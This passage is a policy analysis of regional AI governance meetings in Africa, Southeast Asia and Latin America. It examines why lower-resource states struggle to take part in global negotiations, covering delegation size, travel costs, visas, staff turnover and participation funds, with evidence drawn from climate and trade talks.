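African governments might do better to set a date for a decision that AI companies care about. For example, fifteen health ministries could announce that from January 2028 they will buy chatbots for clinics only if the seller has tested them in the patients' main languages. They could agree on the tests at a regional forum in 2027. A company that didn't run the tests would lose those sales, even if its own government opposed the rule.

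## What regional AI meetings have produced so far

Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have held regional meetings on AI since at least 2023. These meetings have led to declarations, voluntary guides, computing time for start-ups and very large funding pledges. But there is no well-known case of a government using a text from these meetings to change the outcome of a global negotiation.

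| Meeting | Convened by | Known funding | Held again? | Text | Used in a global negotiation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Summit on Africa, Kigali, April 2025 | Rwanda, with the World Economic Forum | Some support from the Gates Foundation | No second summit widely reported | Africa Declaration on AI | No clear sign |
| AU policy dialogue, Addis Ababa, May 2025 | AU Commission, Ethiopia and a think tank | Not public | Second edition announced for February 2026 | Communiqué | No clear sign |
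| Nairobi AI Forum, February 2026 | Kenya, Italy and the UN Development Programme | Computing time from Italy and American companies | First edition | A list of projects | No text to use |
| UN Regional Dialogue, Addis Ababa, April 2026 | Two UN regional commissions | Not public | First edition, within a regular science forum | Addis Ababa Declaration | Written for Geneva, effect unclear |
| ASEAN digital ministers | Southeast Asian governments | Not public | Every year | Two guides, a roadmap and a plan for a safety network | No joint demand so far |
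| Latin American and Caribbean ministers | Chile, then Uruguay, with UNESCO and the development bank CAF | Not public | Yes, in 2023 and 2024 | Santiago and Montevideo declarations | No clear sign |

Most organisers haven't published a budget, so the table shows only the funding that they or their sponsors have announced.

### Nearly every African state signed in Kigali

Rwanda's technology ministry and a policy centre in Kigali hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa with the World Economic Forum, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025). Attendance was by invitation only, and the Government of Rwanda's *GAISA25 Partnership Deck* lists 1,000 planned participants. Ministers and officials from 52 of the African Union's 55 members signed the summit's declaration, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The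 Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic did not sign.

At least 46 of those 52 states had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN Advisory Body's count. A two-day regional meeting therefore got a common text on AI signed by many governments that the global initiatives had failed to reach. But signing was easy, because the declaration lists many things that "we shall" establish without saying when, or how much each government will pay.

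African governments also had help with the text. The Kenyan technology company Qhala, the Rwandan centre and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, coordinated the work, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch (Techarena, 2025). Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa* reports that the foundation also signed a three-year, $7.5 million agreement with Rwanda at the summit to expand the use of AI there.

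The declaration's biggest promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Nine months later, the fund was still "largely on paper", and nobody had settled who would contribute, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

The signatories have had more success with the Africa AI Council, which the declaration also endorsed. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwandan president Paul Kagame, established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). It has seven ministers and eight independent members, who represent organisations including the Gates Foundation, Microsoft, Google and the telephone company Orange, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*. The council first met in person in March 2026,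 alongside a telecommunications trade show in Barcelona, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026).

These members may help the Council attract investment, but ministers are a minority on it. The Council could hardly lead the collective bargaining that Segun and colleagues want, because Microsoft and Google would be on both sides of the negotiation.

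### Preparing for Geneva

The African Union held its own policy dialogue a month after Kigali, as part of a technology expo in Addis Ababa. People from more than 40 African countries attended, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). Their communiqué promised joint work on infrastructure, data, computing power, skills and research, partly to reduce the risks of AI to society. ITU lists both this communiqué and the Kigali declaration in its annual report on AI governance, which suggests that people outside Africa have noticed the texts but doesn't show that any negotiator has used them.

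The UN's Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa had a clearer purpose. It was meant to supply "concrete policy messages" for the Geneva meeting, according to *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa*, by the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). UNECA organised the dialogue with its counterpart for Western Asia, as part of a science forum that UNECA's *Draft programme of work* (2026) scheduled for 26 and 27 April 2026. López and Tammsaar, who ran the Geneva meeting and would write the global summary, both addressed the dialogue online, so they heard African views more than two months beforehand. The participants produced an Addis Ababa Declaration and a longer report.

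It is hard to tell whether the declaration had any effect, because the organisers took much of their agenda from the UN. One of their objectives, to examine the social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions of AI, was almost the same as the title of a Geneva session, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). If the Geneva summary resembles the African declaration, both may be following the General Assembly's resolution. An unusual African demand that later appeared in the UN's text would be better evidence of an effect.

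African states don't seem to have treated the Addis Ababa Declaration as a common position. Four days before the Geneva meeting, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) still described the meeting as an opportunity for Africa "if African delegations arrive with a coordinated position". It warned that African states would otherwise keep negotiating one by one with larger powers.

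### What Nairobi delivered

The Nairobi AI Forum produced no declaration, but it may have helped its participants more than any of the other meetings did. Kenya, Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) promoted it as a working meeting on infrastructure, partnerships and finance, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026*. Its main contribution was 1.5 million hours of computing on graphics processing units for 130 African innovators, as UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports. Divided equally, that is about 11,500 hours each, or one chip running continuously for 16 months.

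This computing time is enough to adapt an existing model to an African language, but not to build a frontier model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train a single model in 2024, nearly twice what all 130 innovators received together.

The forum also began designing the AI 10 Billion Initiative, whose stated aim is to create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. The full $10 billion would come to about $222 per job. That is too little to create a lasting job, so the target is realistic only if the initiative attracts many times more in private investment.

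### ASEAN's slow safety network

The eleven-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) comes closest to having a standing regional forum on AI. Its digital ministers meet every year, most recently in Hanoi in January 2026 and next in Brunei in January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), a working group on AI governance handles external relations. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, followed by a supplement on generative AI and a roadmap in 2025.

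In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish ASEAN AI SAFE, a regional AI safety network. The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left its working methods and funding to their ministers, with Malaysia to draft a proposal. By January 2026, ASEAN had chosen Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat, which would help governments with training, regulation and safeguards, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

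The network is already late. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected it to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In July 2026, he promised it "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*). No launch seems to have been widely reported since.

This may be partly because ASEAN's chair changes every year. Malaysia, which proposed the network, held the chair in 2025. The Philippines took over in 2026 and asked for a hub to help small businesses use AI (GMA News, *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs*, 2026). Singapore, the next chair, plans to promote AI adoption and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). None of this prevents work on safety, but the network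 has lost the attention that an enthusiastic chair can give it.

ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) warned that Malaysia's new AI office needed to develop its own rules and knowledge before it could credibly lead the region.

ASEAN governments are willing to accept binding rules when they see a commercial benefit. They have negotiated a legally binding digital economy agreement that includes cooperation on AI, and Kao said they would sign it in November 2026. Cai and Guan argue that any uniform binding framework would probably fail at ASEAN's weakest member, so guidelines are the only realistic way to govern AI in the region. The digital agreement suggests this is too pessimistic, and governments may want trade more than they want safety rules.

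ASEAN has also not turned its texts into a shared demand at the UN. In September 2026 Singapore proposed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). It did so in its own national statement. A similar proposal from all eleven members would have had more weight, but Singapore would first have had to persuade ten governments with much less experience of testing AI.

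Non-profits can do some of that persuading. AI Safety Asia, for example, trains officials and brings policymakers and researchers together across the region. It can keep working when the ASEAN chair changes, and it doesn't need the consent of eleven governments to hold a workshop. But it can't commit any government to a position, and it depends on donors.

### Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Arab states

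Latin American and Caribbean ministers began meeting on AI earlier than most. In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, Chile hosted a meeting in Santiago with UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. The resulting Santiago Declaration drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and proposed a working group to set up a regional council on AI. Colombia hosted another ministerial meeting in Cartagena in August 2024. Two months later, ministers in Montevideo adopted a roadmap covering regulation, jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure.

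These meetings have probably influenced national policy more than they have influenced the UN. Costa Rica and Uruguay both completed national AI strategies in 2024, and Cai and Guan report that UNESCO, CAF and the European Union helped draft them. So ideas have mainly moved from global texts to the region and then into national policy. This can help a small ministry that would otherwise have to write a strategy from scratch, but representation requires that some ideas from the region also reach the global texts.

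Countries in the region also disagree on whether to regulate AI. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, while Argentina opposes regulating AI in advance. Ministers from both countries could sign a declaration in favour of ethical AI, but they would find it much harder to agree on mandatory testing.

Caribbean states have a policy roadmap that UNESCO's office in Jamaica helped to write, and Barbados gained attention by hosting the Bridgetown summit. The Pacific islands have less. Their digital ministers adopted the Lagatoi Declaration in Papua New Guinea in 2023, but it concerns digital development in general. Fiji plans an AI framework within its digital strategy but has no separate AI strategy. Cai and Guan expect the main Caribbean and Pacific organisations to be heard on AI mostly when the global agenda suits them and they have outside support.

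Saudi Arabia has taken the lead among Arab states and can pay for its own meetings. It has held global AI summits in Riyadh since 2020. At the 2024 summit, it joined ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim countries, in launching a charter on AI for the Islamic world. The charter extends well beyond the Arab region, and Saudi Arabia, its main sponsor, is also one of the world's most ambitious buyers of AI chips. The UN commission for Western Asia offers a less commercial alternative, and its part in the African dialogue suits North African countries that belong to both regions.

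### Jobs, languages and the meaning of safety

Little of this activity concerned dangerous frontier models. Five of the seven headings that group the Kigali declaration's commitments are talent, data, computing, markets and investment. The declaration calls for safeguards against harm and endorses an African scientific panel that would study both risks and opportunities, but it does not mention testing models or reporting incidents. In Nairobi, the project most closely related to safety was a programme to help start-ups defend against cyberattacks. ASEAN's network is the only major regional plan with safety as its main purpose.

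Sponsors contributed to this emphasis. The Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* presents the Kigali meeting mainly in terms of young workers and economic growth. However, most African governments would probably have chosen similar subjects without sponsors. Cai and Guan find that countries with poor infrastructure care most about farming, health, schools and digital identity, and resist attempts to reduce AI governance to the safety of frontier models.

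Many participants also use "safety" more broadly to include lost jobs, neglected languages and dependence on foreign suppliers. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures*, an agenda for the Geneva meeting, goes further and argues that justice should guide African policy on AI.

There are good reasons for a wide definition of AI safety. If a hospital in Malawi used a foreign model to decide which patients need a doctor first, and the company withdrew it over a payment dispute, patients could die even though the model never made a mistake. Engineers treat reliable supply as part of the safety of electricity and clean water, and a health minister could reasonably think about AI the same way. There may also be a tactical reason, since powerful governments have agreed to discuss AI safety and a demand about jobs may get more attention under that heading.

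But a definition this wide crowds the agenda, as the white paper's long list of risks would, and may leave very little time for frontier models. African states have as much to lose as rich states do from a frontier model that helps somebody make a pathogen, and they have fewer hospital beds for treating the sick. If their own meetings leave the subject out, other governments will make the decisions about frontier models for them.

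Kao said ASEAN's members agree that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". "Replace" could refer to jobs. "Surpass" would be an extraordinary commitment if ASEAN meant it literally, because several leading companies are trying to build AI that surpasses humans, and ASEAN does not appear to have asked any of them to stop trying.

One solution is to divide the problem among ministers. ASEAN's labour ministers are preparing a separate declaration on labour markets amid economic and technological change, Inquirer reports. An African forum could similarly leave wages and retraining to labour ministries. It should keep language on its own agenda, because a model is unsafe if its safeguards fail in Kiswahili.

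### Large builders and small buyers

A regional position also depends on neighbouring countries wanting similar things from AI. Cai and Guan compared about 22 countries and regions on several measures, including a ranking of 195 economies by how ready their governments are for AI, and the differences were very large.

| Country | Readiness rank | Data centres | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 60 | Owns a company that builds data centres and models |
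| India | 27 | 296 | Funds a $1.25 billion national programme with over 38,000 graphics processors |
| South Africa | 65 | 64 | Has about a quarter of Africa's data centres |
| Rwanda | 74 | 3 | Hosts summits and tries out AI in health, farming and schools |
| Fiji | 108 | No figure | Relies heavily on foreign technology |
| Cambodia | 118 | 10 | Buys mainly from Chinese and Japanese companies |

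Rwanda shows that a country can host an AI meeting without building AI itself. It has only three data centres, but it held the meeting where nearly all African countries signed a declaration. Hosting gave Rwanda influence over the text and a deal with the Gates Foundation, but it did not change who makes the models that Rwandans use.

Gaps within a region can be as wide as those between regions. Singapore and Cambodia both belong to ASEAN, but Singapore ranks 7th for readiness and Cambodia 118th. At the AU's dialogue in Addis Ababa, Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure, said that more than 83 percent of African funding for AI start-ups in early 2025 went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

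These gaps matter when governments discuss specific rules. The Kigali declaration promises an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. That would benefit a software company in Cape Town or Nairobi, but Malawi would still depend on a foreign supplier, though a closer one, and might have to turn down a cheaper or better product from elsewhere. A rule that African data must stay in Africa would divide the same countries, because those with data centres would gain customers and the others would have to pay them.

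More equipment doesn't always mean better government. South Africa released a draft AI policy in April 2026 and quickly withdrew it after people found that it cited sources an AI system had invented. The draft would have created a safety research institute and several other bodies.

Cai and Guan sort Global South countries into four types by their capabilities and goals. The types are a rough guide at best. Uruguay is grouped with the Pacific islands in a type the report describes as weak in nearly everything, yet it ranks 55th for readiness, ahead of South Africa and Mexico, which are in a supposedly stronger group. Cambodia is also in the weakest group, although ASEAN, to which it belongs, is the model for another.

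Their broader conclusion is more convincing. They doubt that the Global South will form a single bloc on AI soon, and expect loose cooperation on a few practical subjects, such as cheaper computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They also recommend contracts that let a government change suppliers without losing its data. India and Fiji could both support a standard contract with such terms, though India might also hope that governments would switch to Indian suppliers.

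### What outside sponsors offer

Poorer regions can rarely afford everything they want from AI, so outside powers can gain influence by offering them help. The form of these offers varies more than their purpose.

European governments provide computing time, technical advice and ready-made rules. Italy organised the Nairobi forum under the Mattei Plan, its programme for cooperation with Africa, and Germany's development agency sent a speaker to the UN dialogue in Addis Ababa. The European Union's AI Act is a convenient model for governments with few lawyers, and Thailand is drafting a law based on it. But a country that copies the Act may adopt obligations it can't enforce. A study described by iAfrica calls Africa's position "regulatory dependency" and proposes a $200 million fund for African AI governance over five years, along with a dialogue between African and European regulators.

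American influence comes mostly from companies and foundations. Amazon and Microsoft contributed computing credits in Nairobi, and Microsoft and Google have seats on the Africa AI Council. The US government also offers training. In the chairman's statement from its summit with the United States, ASEAN (2025) thanked Washington for cybersecurity courses for officials and recalled the previous year's joint statement on AI. These offers give officials useful skills and contacts, but countries that rely on American chips can lose access to those chips when export rules change.

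China offers affordable infrastructure, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a diplomatic programme focused on development and national sovereignty. Cai and Guan describe these offers favourably, though they also warn of technological dependence and problems with cross-border data rules. Their university is in Shanghai, and they wrote the report for the city's World AI Conference, so their praise deserves some caution.

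China's largest diplomatic project on AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 with a headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation had recruited 38 members by August 2026, whereas ASEAN's safety network still did not formally exist nine months after eleven governments agreed to create it. Only ten of the organisation's founders were African, fewer than a fifth of the continent's states and far fewer than the 52 that signed in Kigali. Membership also reveals little about a government's views, because the organisation has hardly had time to ask its members for anything.

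There is little evidence that sponsorship has changed recipients' positions. When Kao spoke in Shanghai, he praised Chinese leadership on AI and called for closer coordination with China, as would be polite for a guest. In the same speech, he described American and European policies in neutral or favourable terms. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked for more cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI safeguards in November 2026. IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reports that ASEAN and India promised the next day to use AI responsibly in disaster management. Kenya, Italy's partner in Nairobi, also signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal for mandatory testing.

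Most governments seem to draw on whatever sources they can. Cai and Guan describe countries that copy European data law, rent American cloud services, accept Chinese infrastructure and quote UNESCO on ethics. This is sensible, although a small regulator then has to make rules from four sources work together.

Sponsors may influence what a meeting discusses more than how governments vote. When an Italian minister brings computing time to Nairobi, start-ups and investors will fill the programme, which can crowd out a session on frontier risks without the minister forbidding it. Researchers could test for influence on votes by comparing the voting records of countries that joined China's organisation with those of similar countries that didn't, before and after the first group joined. Even then, a government might have joined because it already agreed with China.

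If the United States sent its letter telling 35 countries to choose between groupings, that would be a harder test. Governments that now take help from both sides would have to give some of it up, and their choices would show how much they value each sponsor's help.

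## Why lower-resource states drop out, and what keeps them in

A sponsor can pay for a meeting, but each government still has to find somebody to send, decide what that person should ask for, and act on the result. Lower-resource states often manage to send someone but struggle with the other two tasks. The best evidence comes from studies of the UN climate talks, whose organisers have published participant lists since 1995. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI meetings. The UN counted 163 delegations at its Geneva dialogue in July 2026, but that count would not distinguish a lone diplomat from a team of fifty.

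### Too many rooms for a small delegation

*Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers, 2012) found that climate delegations had grown very unevenly. The first COP, in 1995, had 757 delegates from 170 countries, and the Copenhagen conference of 2009 had 10,591 from 194, according to *Call to modernize antiquated climate negotiations* (2012), a summary from Schroeder's university. The average delegation therefore grew from four or five people to about 55, but in Copenhagen China had 233 delegates and Haiti had seven. Small developing countries had reduced their delegations, while most of the G7 and five large emerging economies had sent more people.

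Delegation size matters at climate conferences because many sessions take place at once. An observer at the 2014 conference counted at least 17 simultaneous meetings, so a team of three would have missed at least 14 of them. Talks also run late, and a large delegation can work in shifts. The 2019 conference ended more than 40 hours after its planned finish, and some delegates from poorer countries may have left by then to catch their flights.

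Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, estimate that a country needs about 15 delegates to follow a COP properly. They acknowledge that this threshold is rough, since it rests partly on negotiators' opinions, including one suggestion of ten, and on a report that teams of about 17 were struggling. Between 2015 and 2023, 105 countries sent 15 or fewer people to at least one COP.

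Many poor countries now send far more people to climate talks than they did in Copenhagen. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (Martinez, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) found that the average delegation from sub-Saharan Africa was about 320 percent larger in 2015–2018 than in 2000–2014, compared with an increase of 118 percent in other regions. The region had 21 of the 50 largest delegations, up from 8. However, some of the extra people may have been campaigners or business representatives who needed a badge, and the growth was concentrated at the most prominent meetings. Guinea sent 398 delegates to the Paris conference in 2015 and Côte d'Ivoire sent 338, but each sent only two to the next technical session in Bonn.

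*Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) covers 112 countries with at most 11 million people and their attendance at 54 climate meetings from 1995 to 2019. On average, 13 of the 112 were absent from each COP and 27 from each technical session between COPs. The Bahamas attended 25 of 26 COPs but only 10 of 28 technical sessions. A government that skips the technical sessions can still give a speech at the COP, but it will often be responding to a text that others have already shaped.

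Lists of registered participants can overstate small states' attendance at climate talks. Carbon Brief (2021) reported that Vanuatu and Samoa had registered teams for that year's conference in Glasgow but could not send them. Judged by registration, almost no country dropped out of the 2025 conference in Belém. Only Afghanistan, Myanmar, San Marino and the United States did not register a delegation, according to Eco-Business' *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?*.

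It is also unproven, according to Martinez and colleagues, that larger delegations negotiate more successfully. They note that delegation size did not clearly predict success in Weiler's study of climate bargaining, even when Weiler left national wealth out of the analysis. But a delegation below some minimum size can't learn what the others are discussing.

### Distance, visas and language

Kaya and Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, modelled the size of national delegations at every COP from 1995 to 2015, using 4,011 observations. Other things being equal, each extra thousand miles between a country's capital and the conference reduced its delegation by about 3.1 percent. Fiji's capital is roughly 10,000 miles from Bonn, so distance alone would shrink its delegation there by about 27 percent.

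Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, sent delegations about 50% larger than those of otherwise similar countries. Vulnerability to climate change had little effect on delegation size. If AI meetings follow the same pattern, governments with an AI industry to protect will send the most people, and those that mainly fear AI's harms will send few.

Kaya and Schofield also write that a 1 percent rise in a country's emissions per person enlarges its delegation by 6.7 percent, but this must be a mistake. Their model uses the logarithms of both quantities, so the coefficient of 0.067 means an increase of 0.067 percent. Doubling emissions per person would enlarge a delegation by only about 5 percent. The finding on OPEC is therefore better evidence that economic interests matter.

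Visas can stop people who have the money to travel. Switzerland belongs to Europe's Schengen area, whose members refused nearly half of the short-stay visa applications made in Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal in 2024, compared with about 15 percent worldwide. Government officials are probably refused much less often than ordinary applicants, but the academics and campaigners who often advise small delegations may have to apply in the same way as tourists. The second UN dialogue on AI will be in New York, and the American entry bans of 2025 exempted people with official UN visas but not most outside experts.

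Language is a less visible obstacle. The UN interprets formal sessions into six languages, but not Portuguese, so officials from Angola and Mozambique have to work in a foreign language even in those sessions. Small drafting groups at the climate talks usually work in English without interpreters, and a delegate who needs an extra minute to understand an amendment may miss the chance to object. Researchers have not measured this effect well, partly because many of the countries concerned are also poor, which makes the effects of language and poverty hard to separate.

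### Officials who leave and instructions that never come

Small states have trouble keeping good negotiators as well as paying for them. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* (Jones, Deere-Birkbeck and Woods, 2010) drew on the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states. It found that recruiting, training and keeping capable officials was a greater challenge than the low number of posts. Low pay, poor career prospects and frequent reshuffles drove officials away, and those who stayed often received little direction from their capitals.

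Staff turnover hurts the smallest delegations most. If one of two negotiators retires, the delegation may lose half its experience. Klöck and Castro found that experience varied most among the smallest delegations, but that the most experienced delegations had only a handful of people. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands deliberately sent the same teams to every session. A government with two good negotiators can therefore do well if it keeps them in their jobs.

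Even experienced negotiators need instructions from their governments. Some diplomats at the UN describe asking their government for a position and hearing nothing until the discussion was over, because the minister had too many other decisions to make. Across 520 international negotiations, smaller states were least likely to use their equal right to speak when they had neither a supportive regional group nor a government that could prepare positions effectively.

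Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, studied votes on recurring resolutions. They found that states with little money could not develop their own position on every subject. Such states may be easier to persuade or pressure as a vote approaches, so they have good reason to settle a position on AI at home before a large power or a company offers them one.

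Embassies can fill some of the gap, but small states have few of them. Fiji is among the most active Pacific states in Europe, yet it has no embassy in Germany, where the technical climate sessions take place. Its few staff in Geneva cover all the UN agencies there as well as neighbouring countries, according to The Round Table, a Commonwealth journal. An AI negotiation would add to their workload.

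Regional organisations do not automatically give their members a voice, and larger ones are not always more vocal. *Regional organisations in the UNGA* (Panke, Lang and Wiedemann, 2017) found that the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) and ASEAN were more vocal in General Assembly negotiations than the African Union, which has several times as many members as either. The comparison may understate African activity, because African states also negotiate at the UN through the African Group.

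Some countries are absent for reasons other than a shortage of staff. A government may deliberately skip a General Assembly vote to avoid offending an ally, and travel grants would not change that decision. More than 50 countries have also temporarily lost their vote since 1990 because they had not paid their dues.

### Five AI meetings for three officials

Suppose Malawi's government has three officials who work on AI and wants to attend five of the main meetings of 2026. The allowances in this budget are rounded estimates of about the size of the UN's daily subsistence allowance for each city, which covers a hotel, meals and local transport. The fares are rough estimates for economy-class return flights from Lilongwe.

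| Meeting | Meeting days | Days away | Nights × allowance | Fare | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit, New Delhi, February | 5 | 7 | 6 × $250 | $1,200 | $2,700 |
| UN regional dialogue, Addis Ababa, April | 2 | 4 | 3 × $200 | $600 | $1,200 |
| UN dialogue and AI for Good summit, Geneva, July | 5 | 7 | 6 × $450 | $1,500 | $4,200 |
| General Assembly week, New York, September | 5 | 9 | 6 × $450 | $1,800 | $4,500 |
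| AI safety summit, Bridgetown, November | 1 | 5 | 2 × $400 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | $8,300 | $7,300 | $15,600 |

The budget assumes that no sponsor pays, that each official arrives the day before a meeting and leaves the day after, and that trips to New York and Bridgetown take two days each way. It leaves out visas, insurance and salaries.

Sending two officials to all five meetings would cost $31,200 and take them away for a combined 64 days. If the real allowances were a quarter higher, the total cost would rise by about $4,000. If each official also spent three days preparing for each meeting and two days writing it up, the meetings would take 114 of the roughly 660 days that three people work in a year, or about a sixth.

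At the same prices, sending two officials from each of the UN's 92 least developed, landlocked developing and small island states to all five meetings would cost about $2.9 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the $3 billion target for the proposed Global Fund for AI. Rich countries could easily pay for this, but attendance does not seem to be the main problem.

But the same three officials also have to write the national AI strategy, advise hospitals on buying software and answer questions from parliament. The budget omits the Nairobi forum, the Shanghai conference, the AU's own meetings and every online consultation. Meeting dates also clash. The Bridgetown summit took place during ITU's conference in Doha, which ran from 9 to 27 November 2026, and a UN committee voted on AI governance in New York two days after Bridgetown. A ministry responsible for both telecommunications and AI would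 have needed people in all three cities.

Malawi's officials could attend all five meetings and still have no demand to make, because work agreed at one meeting may never be finished. For example, one of them might agree in Geneva to draft a joint demand with Zambia for safety tests in Chichewa, which is spoken in both countries. The draft would need evidence from the health ministry, advice from a lawyer and the minister's approval, but in August the official would have to prepare for New York instead. If the ministry then moved the official to another department in October, the successor could go to Bridgetown without having seen the draft.

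### Nine years to bring a treaty into force

African governments had a similar problem with the convention on cybersecurity and data protection they adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. Only 15 AU members had to ratify it for it to take effect. To ratify it, a government usually needs approval from its cabinet and parliament, and must then deposit a formal document with the AU.

Senegal was the first country to ratify the convention, in 2016. Two more had ratified it by the end of 2018, and the total reached eight by mid-2020. Mauritania became the fifteenth in May 2023, and the convention took effect the next month, almost nine years after its adoption. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the fifteen.

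The convention's breadth probably caused much of the delay. It covers electronic commerce, personal data, cybersecurity and cybercrime, so several ministries had to agree before a parliament could act. Each member must also have an independent data protection authority, which costs money every year. Some governments already had other options. Senegal, Mauritius and Ghana also joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, and West African states had their own regional rules on data protection.

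A government could also adopt much of the convention's substance without ratifying it. South Africa passed a data protection law in 2013, and Kenya passed one in 2019. African governments therefore did more than the slow ratification suggests, but the delay left them without a common set of obligations for nine years. One of those obligations bears directly on AI because it limits important decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing.

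Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation. African leaders signed the continental free trade agreement in March 2018, and it took effect fourteen months later, even though it needed 22 ratifications. The same governments and many of the same parliaments moved much faster on trade because presidents cared about it and expected gains from it. An AI forum would need at least a few presidents or ministers who want its recommendations to become law.

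### What the African Union can afford

The AU has tried for years to rely less on outside money. Rwandan president Paul Kagame reported in a January 2017 review of the organisation that donors paid for 97 percent of its programmes. By December 2016, only 25 of its then 54 members had paid that year's dues in full, and 15 had paid nothing. AU leaders had agreed in 2016 that members should fund the organisation through a 0.2 percent levy on eligible imports, but many governments were slow to introduce it.

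Members have since taken on more of the cost. The AU's 2024 budget was about $600 million. Members were due to pay roughly $200 million of that, and outside partners were expected to supply most of the rest. Members' money goes largely to salaries and running costs, while partners pay for much of the programme work. So the AU can often find a donor for a conference on a new subject, but has more trouble funding an official to check a year later what governments did.

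Aid cuts have made it harder for lower-resource states to keep participating. The OECD reported that aid fell 9 percent in 2024 and projected a further fall of 9 to 17 percent in 2025, with steeper losses in sub-Saharan Africa. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025. The UN, whose Economic Commission for Africa helps prepare African positions, also cut its 2026 regular budget by about 15 percent. It is hard to identify a particular AI meeting that these cuts prevented, but depending on the same donors would be a serious risk for a new forum.

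### Paying for people to attend

The UN climate convention's participation fund finances two delegates from each eligible developing country at a COP, and three from each least developed country or small island state. Klöck and colleagues point out that without the fund, many governments could not attend the technical sessions at all. Klöck and Castro found that two-person delegations largely replaced one-person delegations at those sessions after 2008. Travel funding may explain that change, but they did not test this.

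The fund has clearly helped attendance, but there is no good evidence that it has given anybody more influence. The three people it pays for are far fewer than the 15 that Klöck and colleagues recommend, and even four times the current support would pay for only 12. Contributions are also voluntary. When the fund ran short in 2016, only months after the Paris Agreement, poorer countries faced losing support for their negotiators.

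The Codex Trust Fund, which did more than pay for flights, helped countries take part in Codex, the UN-backed body that sets international food standards. These standards matter to poor exporters because governments use them in trade disputes. The first fund ran from 2003 to 2015 and helped more than 2,000 people attend meetings. Countries were supposed to pay for themselves once the support ended. Some did, while others sent fewer people or stopped coming.

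A second Codex fund, started in 2016, instead gives countries grants of up to three years to build the national committees that study proposals and prepare positions. The organisers had evidently concluded that a funded delegate could achieve little without a working committee at home. The second fund is probably the most useful precedent for AI, since a similar grant could pay for the health ministry's evidence and the lawyer's advice in the Malawian example.

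A fellowship has paid for women diplomats' training and travel for UN cybersecurity talks since 2020. Its first sponsors included Australia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Women gave about half of the statements at some later sessions, which is unusual in UN security negotiations, so the fellowship seems to have helped more women speak as well as attend. It is harder to show that fellows changed the texts, because their governments might have made the same points through somebody else.

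The Human Rights Council's trust fund has a more promising record. Since 2014, it has paid for officials from least developed countries and small island states to attend. The Bahamas and the Marshall Islands later won seats on the Council, and the Marshall Islands helped lead the successful 2021 campaign for a UN expert on climate change and human rights. These gains were not all due to the fund, but the states it supported did more than attend meetings.

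### Sharing negotiators and meeting online

In 1997, Caribbean governments set up a joint team of trade negotiators, the Caribbean Regional Negotiating Machinery. It gave small islands access to specialists they could not have hired alone. By the end of 2007, the Caribbean was the only African, Caribbean or Pacific region to have concluded a full trade agreement with the European Union.

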